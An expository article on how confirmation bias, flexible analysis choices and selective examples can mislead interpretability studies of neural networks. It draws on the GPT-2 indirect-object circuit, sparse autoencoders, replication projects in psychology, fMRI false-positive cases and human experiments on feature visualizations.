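# Confirmation bias and researcher degrees of freedom in interpretability studies

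## What interpretability studies claim and how a researcher's choices can mislead

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognizers. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they don't specify what the numbers inside it should compute. An interpretability study makes a claim about what some internal part of the network represents or computes. Much of the current interest comes from AI safety, where researchers hope to find deception or other faults that a network can have despite good test scores.

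In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often validate their methods by whether the results look plausible, without rigorous testing. Plausible explanations are easy to find in a large network, and researchers make many choices while looking for them. Another survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), lists cherry-picking and confirmation bias among the reasons that accounts of a model's internals are incomplete or too optimistic.

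### The basic terms, on one sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

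A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each place in the sequence is a **token position**. The text then passes through a stack of **layers**, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. At every position the model keeps a list of numbers, and each layer computes an update from that list and adds it to the list. Part of each layer is attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, for instance from "Mary" to the final "to". The rest is mostly neurons, which transform the information within each position. A single neuron (or a channel, in an image network) is a **unit**, and the number it outputs for a given input is its **activation**.

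Units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features instead. A **feature** is a direction in the activations, a fixed weighted mix of many units, that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. In the example, they might hope to find a feature for "this name has already appeared". The usual tool for finding features is the **sparse autoencoder (SAE)**, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher sets how many features the SAE may learn (the dictionary size) and how few may be active at once (the sparsity). The SAE doesn't label the features, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate each one and writes a label.

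A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. For example, a researcher could train a probe on the activations at the last position to predict which name occurred twice. If it succeeds, the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats going from "the information is present" to "the model uses it" as a separate inference that needs its own evidence. It cites models that encode grammatical properties their task never required.

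Researchers intervene in a model's computation to find out whether the model uses something. In **activation patching**, the researcher overwrites some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and watches the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For example, a researcher could replace a head's output on the Mary and John sentence with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" drops, the head was carrying something that mattered to that preference.

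A **circuit** is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out one behavior. **Faithfulness** is how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces the full network's behavior. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads and measured its faithfulness with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The full model's logit difference averaged 3.56. Switching off every head outside the circuit lowered it by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

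These tools support claims of different strengths. "The last position contains the repeated name" needs only a probe. "This head matters" needs an intervention, "this head copies names" needs evidence about what the head does when it matters, and "these 26 heads are how the model does the task" needs all of this evidence and more. The last claim can still be wrong even if the circuit has a good faithfulness score. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, because the model had components it could use for the task that the circuit left out.

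### From the first look to the published claim

*How I think about my research process* (Nanda, 2025) divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and distilling the findings for readers. Within that outline, an interpretability researcher usually looks at activations, notices a pattern, names it, intervenes to check it, picks examples to show, and publishes. Every stage involves choices, and the GPT-2 study reports enough detail for readers to see where they were made.

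Researchers make some choices before they see any activations. Wang and colleagues chose the name task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop the repeated one, and output the one that is left. That is sensible for a first attempt, but the task may not be typical. They wrote 15 sentence templates for it. They also intervened only on attention heads, although knocking out all the neuron blocks after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

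Patching showed that a few heads had a large effect on the output, though a researcher has to decide what counts as large. The team then saw that the helpful heads attended mostly to "Mary", guessed that they copy whatever they attend to, and called them Name Mover Heads before testing whether they copy. The test supported the guess, since these heads put the right name among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team says it skipped further checks on some of the other heads for lack of time, but it named those heads confidently too.

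A single label can cover components that behave differently. After knocking out all the Name Movers at once, the team was surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the team named the eight with the strongest effect Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of the eight closely resembled Name Movers, but two attended to both names equally, one favored the wrong name, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. The paper reports these differences, but a reader who remembers only the label will not know about them.

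A researcher who switches off an attention head must choose whether to set its output to zero or replace it with an average, and if an average, which sentences to average over. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The researcher must also choose how to measure success. GPT-2 small favors the right name over the wrong one in nearly every sentence, but the probability it gives to the right name averages 49%. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared several methods and metrics and found that these choices can change the interpretability result. Hu and colleagues conclude that measurement choices are part of the evidence, and that a researcher should ask how far the interpretation depends on them.

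When presenting and publishing results, the researcher decides which sentences to show in the figures, which failed runs to mention, and how broad to make the claim in the title. Nanda warns that people who think about conference acceptance from the start may pick questions that look good or the kinds of evidence that reviewers like.

### Confirmation bias, researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

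**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Suppose a researcher believes that an attention head copies names. They will probably write test sentences full of names, read the outputs that contain names most carefully, and dismiss it as noise when the head copies the word "store". They may never learn that the head copies nouns in general.

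**Researcher degrees of freedom** are the defensible choices in collecting, analyzing and reporting data that a researcher could have made differently. They exist even when the researcher has no expectations about the result. For example, one competent researcher might replace activations with zeros, measure logit difference and count eight backup heads, while another might use averages, measure probability and count five. Confirmation bias distorts results largely through these choices, because a researcher with only one possible analysis has little room to favor an expected result.

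**Forking paths** are choices of analysis that depend on the data seen, so that one reported test stands for many possible ones. The term comes from Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, who wrote about psychology at a time when many of its published findings were coming into doubt. They write y for the data, T for the test and φ for all the settings of the analysis, such as which cases to exclude and which comparison to make, and they distinguish four procedures:

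- T(y): only one possible test exists, and the researcher runs it.
- T(y; φ): many tests are possible, and the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs a single test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best result. This is "fishing".

Gelman and Loken think that most researchers run only one test but choose it based on the data. When critics raise this problem, researchers think they are being accused of fishing, truthfully deny it, and assume this shows that they fixed their settings in advance. Gelman and Loken's example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a math test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological,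 but so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher makes only the comparison the data suggest, and so doesn't notice making a choice.

The same thing can happen with the Mary and John sentences. A researcher expects some late head to move names, patches one at the final position, finds a clear effect and writes it up after that single test. If the final position had shown no effect, the second "John" would have been the natural place to look next. If the logit difference had not changed, the probability of "Mary" might have seemed the better measure. If the effect had appeared only in sentences where "Mary" comes first, the researcher would have reported a finding about word order. Any of these results would have counted as support for "this head moves names", so the risk of a false finding is the risk that at least one of the possible analyses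 shows an effect.

In its statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they had run. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Gelman (2016), commenting on the statement, agreed with the request but thought it insufficient, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses the researchers would have run on other data. Even an honest and complete log of experiments therefore does not show what those analyses would have been.

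Gelman and Loken argue that researchers who would have written a different paper if the data had been different can't claim that chance would rarely produce a result like theirs. They sympathize with the reply that a paper should report what its authors found. They also concede that choices that depend on the data do little harm when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Interpretability studies sometimes meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues, for example, could generate as many sentences as they liked, and the gap between copying scores of 95% and 20% is too large to be an accident of sampling. But a larger sample from the same 15 templates only gives a more precise answer about those templates. It leaves researchers just as free to choose the templates, measure and label, and that freedom matters just as much in a paper that reports no p-values.

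None of this is fraud, which requires someone to invent or alter data or knowingly deceive readers. Gelman and Loken came to regret the words "fishing" and "p-hacking", and even "researcher degrees of freedom", because people took them as accusations of cheating. Gelman (2018) later discussed the misconduct case of the food researcher Brian Wansink in *People are missing the point on Wansink*. He feared that if people dwell on misdeeds, critics may unfairly suspect honest scientists who make statistical errors, and honest scientists with poor methods may decide that their work is fine because they falsify nothing.

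A faulty tool is a different problem, since it misleads researchers whatever they hope to find. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example from OpenAI's model GPT-4. When researchers replaced some of its activations with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features, its performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstruction omitted much of the information the model uses, and would have done so even if the analyst were unbiased. Better SAEs would reduce this loss, but researchers could still select only the features that fit the explanation they prefer.

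### Exploratory and confirmatory work

**Exploratory work** finds a hypothesis, and **confirmatory work** tests a fixed hypothesis on fresh data. Interpretability needs exploration because networks often solve problems in ways nobody would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition using Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Researchers also found the backup heads in GPT-2 unexpectedly. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Nanda tells newcomers that working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project, and that it is normal to be confused and have no plan at that stage. Gelman and Loken, despite their criticism, say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time.

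Testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it can mislead a researcher. A pattern noticed in 50 sentences will still be there when the researcher counts it in the same 50. Nanda cautions that feeling really convinced of a result is very different from the result being true. Where new data are easy to get, Gelman and Loken recommend running an exploratory experiment and then a purely confirmatory one, with a protocol fixed in advance.

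Wang and colleagues ran a test close to the second kind. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a middle sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time. With an extra "John" in the middle sentence instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. This is better evidence than another attention pattern that looks right, because the prediction came from the circuit and could have failed. It is still modest evidence for the circuit in particular because, as they acknowledge, someone could have thought of such simple sentences without it.

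### Millions of quantities and cheap experiments

Two features of the field make these choices more dangerous than they would be in, say, a survey of 100 students. The first is the number of things to look at. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, yet it has 144 attention heads, and counting each head separately at each token position gives some 2,300 candidates for a single sentence of the type Wang and colleagues used. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on teaching these methods to non-experts, notes that a patching experiment in research practice sweeps across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. SAEs raise the number into the millions, and Barez and colleagues describe how language models now write the explanations for such features because people cannot inspect them all by hand. In a collection that large, some feature will seem to match almost any idea, and the number of matches expected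 by chance alone can be calculated.

The second is that experiments are so quick to run. Researchers can read and change any internal state of a network and then rerun the same input, which they can't do with a brain. Nanda advises beginners to aim for a new plot every few minutes. That is good advice for exploring, but an afternoon at this pace can yield dozens of plots, of which perhaps two reach the paper, and readers don't learn about the rest. This speed also removes the usual excuse for skipping confirmation. Testing a result on new names, new templates and a second model often takes minutes or hours, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit people again.

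## What psychology and neuroscience learned from findings that failed to replicate

Psychologists and neuroscientists ran into these problems before most interpretability researchers did, and since about 2010 they have measured how much flexible analysis distorts results. They have simulated it, repeated hundreds of published studies with new data, scanned a dead fish's brain to test for false positives, and given dozens of teams the same dataset to analyze.

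### Four ordinary choices

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. When no real effect exists, a single test fixed in advance still produces a significant result, called a false positive, 5% of the time. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to estimate how much a few common research choices raise that rate. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random samples with 20 simulated participants per group and no true difference between the groups. They ran the analyses a flexible researcher might try on each sample and counted how often at least one was significant. The right-hand column below adds rough counterparts from interpretability, but the percentages apply only to the psychology simulations.

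| What the researcher may choose | False positives | A similar choice in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Logit difference or probability |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Whether to add prompts when the effect is unclear |
| Whether to adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% | Whether to split sentences by which name comes first |
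| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% | Which prompt templates to compare |
| All four | 60.7% | All four |

Each choice looks minor alone, and Simmons and colleagues had met many researchers who thought that checking the data early was harmless. They cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results. In another simulation, a researcher started with 10 people per group and retested after adding each person per group, until the result was significant or each group had 50. This produced a false positive 22% of the time. Even with a stricter significance threshold of 0.01, the four choices together give false positives in 21.5% of samples.

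The team also ran a real experiment in which students at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and then gave their date of birth. In the short write-up, 20 students took part, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger after an adjustment for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040), although a song cannot change anyone's age. The full account, printed later in the same article, includes 34 students and a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. The team had checked the results after roughly every ten students, without fixing a stopping point in advance. It had also asked a dozen questions, including ones about Canadian quarterbacks and the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33. The short version met the reporting standards of the time despite leaving all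 of this out.

Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguous decisions combined with the desire for a result, and they include themselves among the researchers who give in to it. In about 30 articles they reviewed, the cutoff for a reaction time that was "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these cutoffs is defensible, so a researcher can choose the one that gives the better result and sincerely believe it was right.

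The simulation's 61% false-positive rate applies only when there is no real effect and the researcher uses all four freedoms. The simulation doesn't measure how often either is the case, so it can't show that much of psychology is false. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many later articles cited it as a sign of that. To find out how published results hold up, researchers had to repeat the studies.

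### Repeating published studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications, or repeats with new data, of studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. The teams used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, registered the plans publicly, and reported every result. Ninety-seven of the original studies had positive results. If all those effects had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 of the replications should have reached significance, but only 35 did. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

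Results that had barely reached statistical significance replicated least often. Only 2 of the 11 with an original p-value above 0.04 replicated, compared with 20 of the 32 with a p-value below 0.001. Surprising findings also replicated less often. Half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology, where the original effects were weaker and fewer experiments tested the same person repeatedly. The teams' expertise made little difference.

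The replicators fixed their analyses in advance and reported whatever they found, so the project removed flexible analysis and selective publication together. Its results reflect the combined effect of both, plus any unintended changes in the procedure, and don't show how much each contributed.

In 2016 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the same data were consistent with high reproducibility. They pointed out that some replications fail by chance, and that some had differed greatly from the original studies. In one case, the original researchers asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, but the replicators asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. Gilbert and his colleagues also found that about 60% of replications succeeded when the original researchers had endorsed the plan, compared with about 15% when they had not.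 Members of the collaboration replied that this was only a correlation, since researchers who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse a test of it. They concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings, and that neither was yet warranted.

A much larger project has since made chance a less likely explanation for failed replications. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, and the figure for psychology alone was almost the same. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was to be expected,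 because the team selected only positive results, which are more likely to overestimate an effect by chance.

Even so, the figure of one half depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen published measures of replication success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. In the reanalysis *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded. When López-Nicolás combined the two and corrected for bias in the original, the estimates were much closer to the replication's effect size than to the original's. The number of failures is therefore disputable, but both projects found that published effects were on average about twice as large as they should have been, or more. The changed procedures that Gilbert objected to could explain part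 of that difference, but they would have to have affected a great many studies to explain most of it, since about 80% of the papers in the 2026 project had a smaller effect when replicated.

Other choices become visible only when someone tries to rebuild a result from the original data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes an attempt to do this for 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the original researchers' final dataset, but 28% from the raw data. Most of the difficulty was in the earlier steps, such as cleaning the data, excluding cases and constructing variables. Interpretability studies have such steps too, for instance when a researcher drops prompts that the model gets wrong before measuring anything.

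### Searching a brain for activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. A typical scan divides the head into about 130,000 small blocks called voxels, and researchers often run a separate test on each. Even at a threshold of p < 0.001, 130,000 tests on pure noise give about 130 false positives.

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon to show that brain imaging can produce false positives when researchers don't correct for the number of tests. They showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling, then compared these scans with scans taken during rest. At p < 0.001, with a minimum cluster size of three voxels, they found one active cluster in the salmon's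 brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Both clusters disappeared when they applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, even at relaxed thresholds.

The salmon team had only one hypothesis and didn't need to exclude data selectively to get a false finding. They got it by making many comparisons and choosing not to correct for them. Leaving comparisons uncorrected was common. Bennett and colleagues found that 347 of 490 fMRI studies (71%) across five journals in 2008 had corrected, compared with 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Some researchers decided which comparisons to correct based on the results.

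Searching for an effect can also exaggerate it. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality measures, which is higher than the reliability of those measurements should allow. If a personality test has a reliability of 0.8 and a scan has one of 0.7, the highest correlation one can expect between them is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if the underlying quantities match perfectly. The team asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their figures. More than half had computed a correlation for every voxel, kept only the correlations above some threshold, and reported the average of those.

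If a researcher keeps only voxels with a correlation above 0.6, their average correlation will exceed 0.6 even when every voxel contains only noise. Vul and Pashler (2012) recall an earlier case of this circularity, in which a similar analysis of voxels from the nasal cavity gave much the same "findings" as the brain. The same thing happens in a network when a researcher picks the ten attention heads with the largest effect on 50 sentences and then reports their average effect on those 50 sentences. The researcher has to measure the effect on other sentences, because correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this problem.

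Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, only correlations above about 0.68 count as significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, researchers will either miss it or report it at more than twice its size. On this account, researchers can correct properly for multiple comparisons and still publish a greatly inflated correlation.

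### Giving many teams the same data

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) examined how much results vary when competent people analyze the same data and cannot choose the hypothesis. Seventy teams received the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, all fixed beforehand, such as whether activity in a specific brain region rose with the size of a possible gain. No two teams chose the same sequence of analysis steps.

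The teams' answers differed widely. *The Failure of Blobology* reports that 84% of teams said yes to one hypothesis and about 6% said yes to each of two others. On four more, between 23% and 37% said yes, so a journal that received a single team's paper could easily have printed either answer. *The Failure of Blobology* also argues that asking for a yes or no exaggerates the disagreement. This is a fair point, because Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that some teams reached different answers even though their statistical maps were very similar partway through the analysis. But published papers also reduce maps to a yes or no, usually in the title.

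Confirmation bias doesn't always explain such differences. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of their 89 conclusions, 23 supported the hypothesis, 54 rejected it, and 12 were that the data couldn't settle it. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior leanings explained the variation, so choosing unbiased analysts would not have made the answers agree.

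The choices in published papers do seem to favor larger effects, however. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026), at least five researchers independently reanalyzed the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, though 74% reached the same conclusion and just 2% found the opposite. The average effect fell from 0.73 in the original studies to 0.49 in the reanalyses (*Same Data, Divergent Results*, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). If the original choices had been neutral, we would expect the reanalyses to give larger effects about as often as smaller ones. The drop doesn't show whether authors or journals favored the larger results.

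### How far the comparison with interpretability holds

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, argue that machine learning has weaknesses similar to psychology's. Researchers try several ideas on a benchmark, publish the one that works, and may present it as their original hypothesis. Choosing the settings of a training run gives them as much freedom as choosing whether to adjust for father's age does in a psychology study. Positive results are easier to publish, and a neat storyline can distort the evidence. Some psychology journals have responded with Registered Reports, which they accept before the results exist. Bell and Kampman consider the comparison limited because machine learning is fundamentally an applied discipline. But that limit hardly applies to interpretability, whose claims about hidden mechanisms resemble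 a psychologist's more than an engineer's. Interpretability researchers also have more places to look for a result than a brain scan offers, since a single SAE can have millions of features. And because they produce explanations, an appealing story influences their results more than it would influence a benchmark score.

Interpretability researchers have much better access to what they study than psychologists and neuroscientists do, and they can easily get new sentences, so they can avoid the tiny samples that Yarkoni blamed. But for a claim about language models in general, a study of one model has a sample of one, however many sentences it uses. Easy data collection also makes the second choice in Simmons's table easier, because a researcher can keep adding prompts until the effect looks clear.

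Interpretability researchers can also intervene more precisely than psychologists. A psychologist who plays someone a song can't know everything it changes in the listener, whereas an interpretability researcher can target a single attention head. But even a precise intervention may not measure what the researcher wants to know. When the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 were switched off, backup heads took over, so someone who had run only that test could have concluded that the Name Movers did nothing.

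Rerunning an interpretability study is less informative than rerunning a psychology study, because the same code on the same model will nearly always return the same number. A project like the Open Science Collaboration's could therefore find an almost perfect replication record even if many of the interpretations were wrong. Tyner and colleagues warn that even in their own field, an original study and its replication may share a flaw that produces a repeatable but misread result. A better test would change the prompts or the model and keep the analysis fixed. If researchers may also change the measure, they can again choose one that favors their hypothesis, which is why Simmons and colleagues reject looser "conceptual" replications as a remedy. They also doubt that posting data and materials solves the problem, since few readers will run the analyses needed to discover that a result depends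 on one adjustment. The same doubt applies to the code that interpretability researchers often release.

Many interpretability papers report no significance test. They have no 5% error rate for flexible choices to inflate, so the 61% figure from psychology can't be applied to them, and a replicator has no agreed threshold to test against. This doesn't make the papers safer, because researchers instead decide what counts as an effect by judging whether a drop is large or a picture is convincing, which is harder for readers to check than a p-value.

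*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, but it also argues that the salmon comparison has a limit. A routine statistical correction removed the salmon's apparent brain activity, and no such correction will help when several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well. Networks often contain redundant pathways, any of which could produce the behavior, so a researcher can find a real pathway and still be wrong about how the network works. More data of the same kind won't decide between the explanations, and neither will a preregistered analysis that all of them would pass. The researcher needs an intervention for which the explanations predict different outcomes.

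The same paper points to an advantage that interpretability researchers have over psychologists. They can copy a network's architecture, randomize all or part of its weights, and run the identical analysis on the copy. If the explanation looks just as good for the copy, it is weak evidence of what the original network learned. The fish that Bennett's team used as a control differed from a living human subject in more ways than the one the team wanted to test.

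## Judging what a neuron, feature or heat map shows

To label a unit, a researcher usually runs a large set of images or sentences through the network and looks at the ones that activate the unit most strongly. If the top nine images all contain dogs, the researcher labels the unit "dog". The researcher can also generate an image for the unit, using a program that starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the activation. The raw results look noisy, so the developers of this method added constraints that make the images look more natural. Researchers call these synthetic images **feature visualizations**. A **heat map**, or saliency map, colors the parts of a single input that most affect the network's output.

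A label based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly feels more certain than it should. Those images look alike partly because the researcher selected them for high activation, and once the researcher has thought of "dog" after seeing nine of them, a blurry brown shape in the tenth looks like a dog too. The researcher never sees the thousands of images that activate the unit less strongly, or the dogs that don't activate it at all.

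### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The psychologist Peter Wason studied this kind of guessing in 1960. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each triple he told them whether it fitted. A typical student guessed "numbers that go up by two", proposed 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, heard "yes" each time, and announced the guess as the rule. Wason's actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students found it without announcing a wrong rule first.

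Psychologists have repeated the task many times, and usually only a minority of people get the rule right on the first attempt. But about 60% succeeded on the first attempt when Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980) reworded the task, asking people to find two rules, named DAX and MED, instead of one rule and its exceptions.

The finding is solid, but its meaning is less clear. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases that fit your guess is often a sensible strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the true rule is broader than the guess, so every case that fits the guess also fits the rule. If the guess were too broad, the same strategy would soon produce a "no". The students may have used the strategy because it is often sensible, not because they were particularly attached to their guess.

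A researcher who labels a unit can make both mistakes, and each needs a different check.

| The label is | Example | A check that misses the error | A check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | "Dog", for a unit that responds to any furry animal | More pictures of dogs | Pictures of cats and bears |
| Too broad | "Verb", for a feature that responds to one verb | Another look at the top examples | Sentences with other verbs |

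The second row is based on a real case. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature that an existing method had labeled as third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, the top examples would have fitted the wrong label. The paper promotes a rival automatic labeling method, so this case doesn't show how common such errors are.

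People also accept broad labels when rating them. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 online participants rated labels for units in image networks. They gave some "bird" labels high scores for precision, although most of the images showed only heads or only wings.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that raters in earlier studies mostly judged whether a label matched the inputs that most activated a neuron. Such ratings don't show whether the label fits weaker activations, or whether other inputs that match the label activate the neuron. They also depend on the dataset, because the sentences that most activate the same neuron in the language model BERT can suggest different concepts in different collections of text.

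### Choosing which image excites a unit

If people understand a unit from its top examples, they should be able to predict how it responds to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1, an image network used in much of the early work on feature visualization. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine from the low end of its range, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

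The first experiment tested ten people who knew this type of network on 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. The team had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and had not expected them to work better than the synthetic images.

In a second experiment, 10 experts and 13 lay people performed about equally well (p = 0.44), again contrary to the team's expectation. A group of 23 is too small to rule out a modest advantage for experts, but the result gives no reason to trust a label more because an expert wrote it. The number of reference images mattered more than expertise. With only one strongly activating image, which is all that papers often show, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images.

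When participants answered correctly, they said they were very confident much more often with photographs than with synthetic images, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster. That comparison can't show whether they were also confident when they were wrong. In a later online replication, 260 crowd workers got 84% right with photographs but only 65% with synthetic images. The laboratory participants had got 82% right with synthetic images, yet the crowd workers seemed more confident with them. The two groups differed in training and setting, so this is only weak evidence that confidence did not guarantee accuracy.

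Before the main task, the participants rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained a set of photographs for three units. Earlier researchers had singled out all three units as easy to interpret, but the average rating was close to neutral, and individual ratings varied widely.

### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

Supporters of feature visualization had argued that synthetic images can isolate what a unit responds to better than photographs can. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a unit responds to, but an image built from scratch might contain only the part that matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each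 with a gray or colored square over a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

The study used 323 crowd workers, and its main analysis included 50 per condition who had passed attention checks. They got 67% right with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with natural photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of natural and synthetic images, and 60% with no reference images. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd.

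People who saw no reference images still scored 60%. They knew nothing about the unit but could guess that it responds to the main object in the photograph. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%, only about four points below what people scored with reference images. A researcher who tests a label on ordinary photographs may therefore predict the unit's responses fairly well for reasons unrelated to the label.

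The covering square had a fixed size, so it could not always hide exactly the part of the image that mattered, and accuracy varied greatly between units. Despite these limits, the results are evidence against the claim that synthetic images are better than photographs at helping people understand what makes a unit activate.

One reason may be that synthetic images push the network far outside its normal range. In the 2020 experiment, these images activated units about ten times as strongly as the chosen photographs did. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations largely along different paths from natural images. They also altered a network so that its feature visualizations showed whatever they wanted, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Few researchers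 will encounter a network rigged this way, but the result proves that a unit's synthetic image can be completely unrelated to its normal behavior.

### Chosen examples and random examples

Critics have long suspected that papers show units that are unusually easy to interpret. Borowski and colleagues checked this by including nine units picked for being interpretable among their 45. Participants did slightly better on these nine, but the difference was significant only when the team combined the results for both types of reference image (p = 0.035). With ten participants this is a rough measurement, but it suggests that picking easily interpreted units was not the main problem in this literature.

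The choice of examples for each unit has a much larger effect. The 2020 experiment used test photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation range to measure the best performance people could reach. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 crowd workers. With extreme test photographs and natural reference images, accuracy was about 80% for every network. The newest networks were no easier to interpret than Inception V1, which was nearly a decade old.

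For two of the networks, the team then repeated the test with the same reference images but slightly less extreme test photographs. The new photographs came from the 99th percentile, so they still activated the unit more strongly than about 99% of images do. Accuracy dropped sharply, falling nearly to chance with synthetic reference images, and it dropped further at the 95th percentile. Units that people had found easy in the extreme test did not reliably stay easy.

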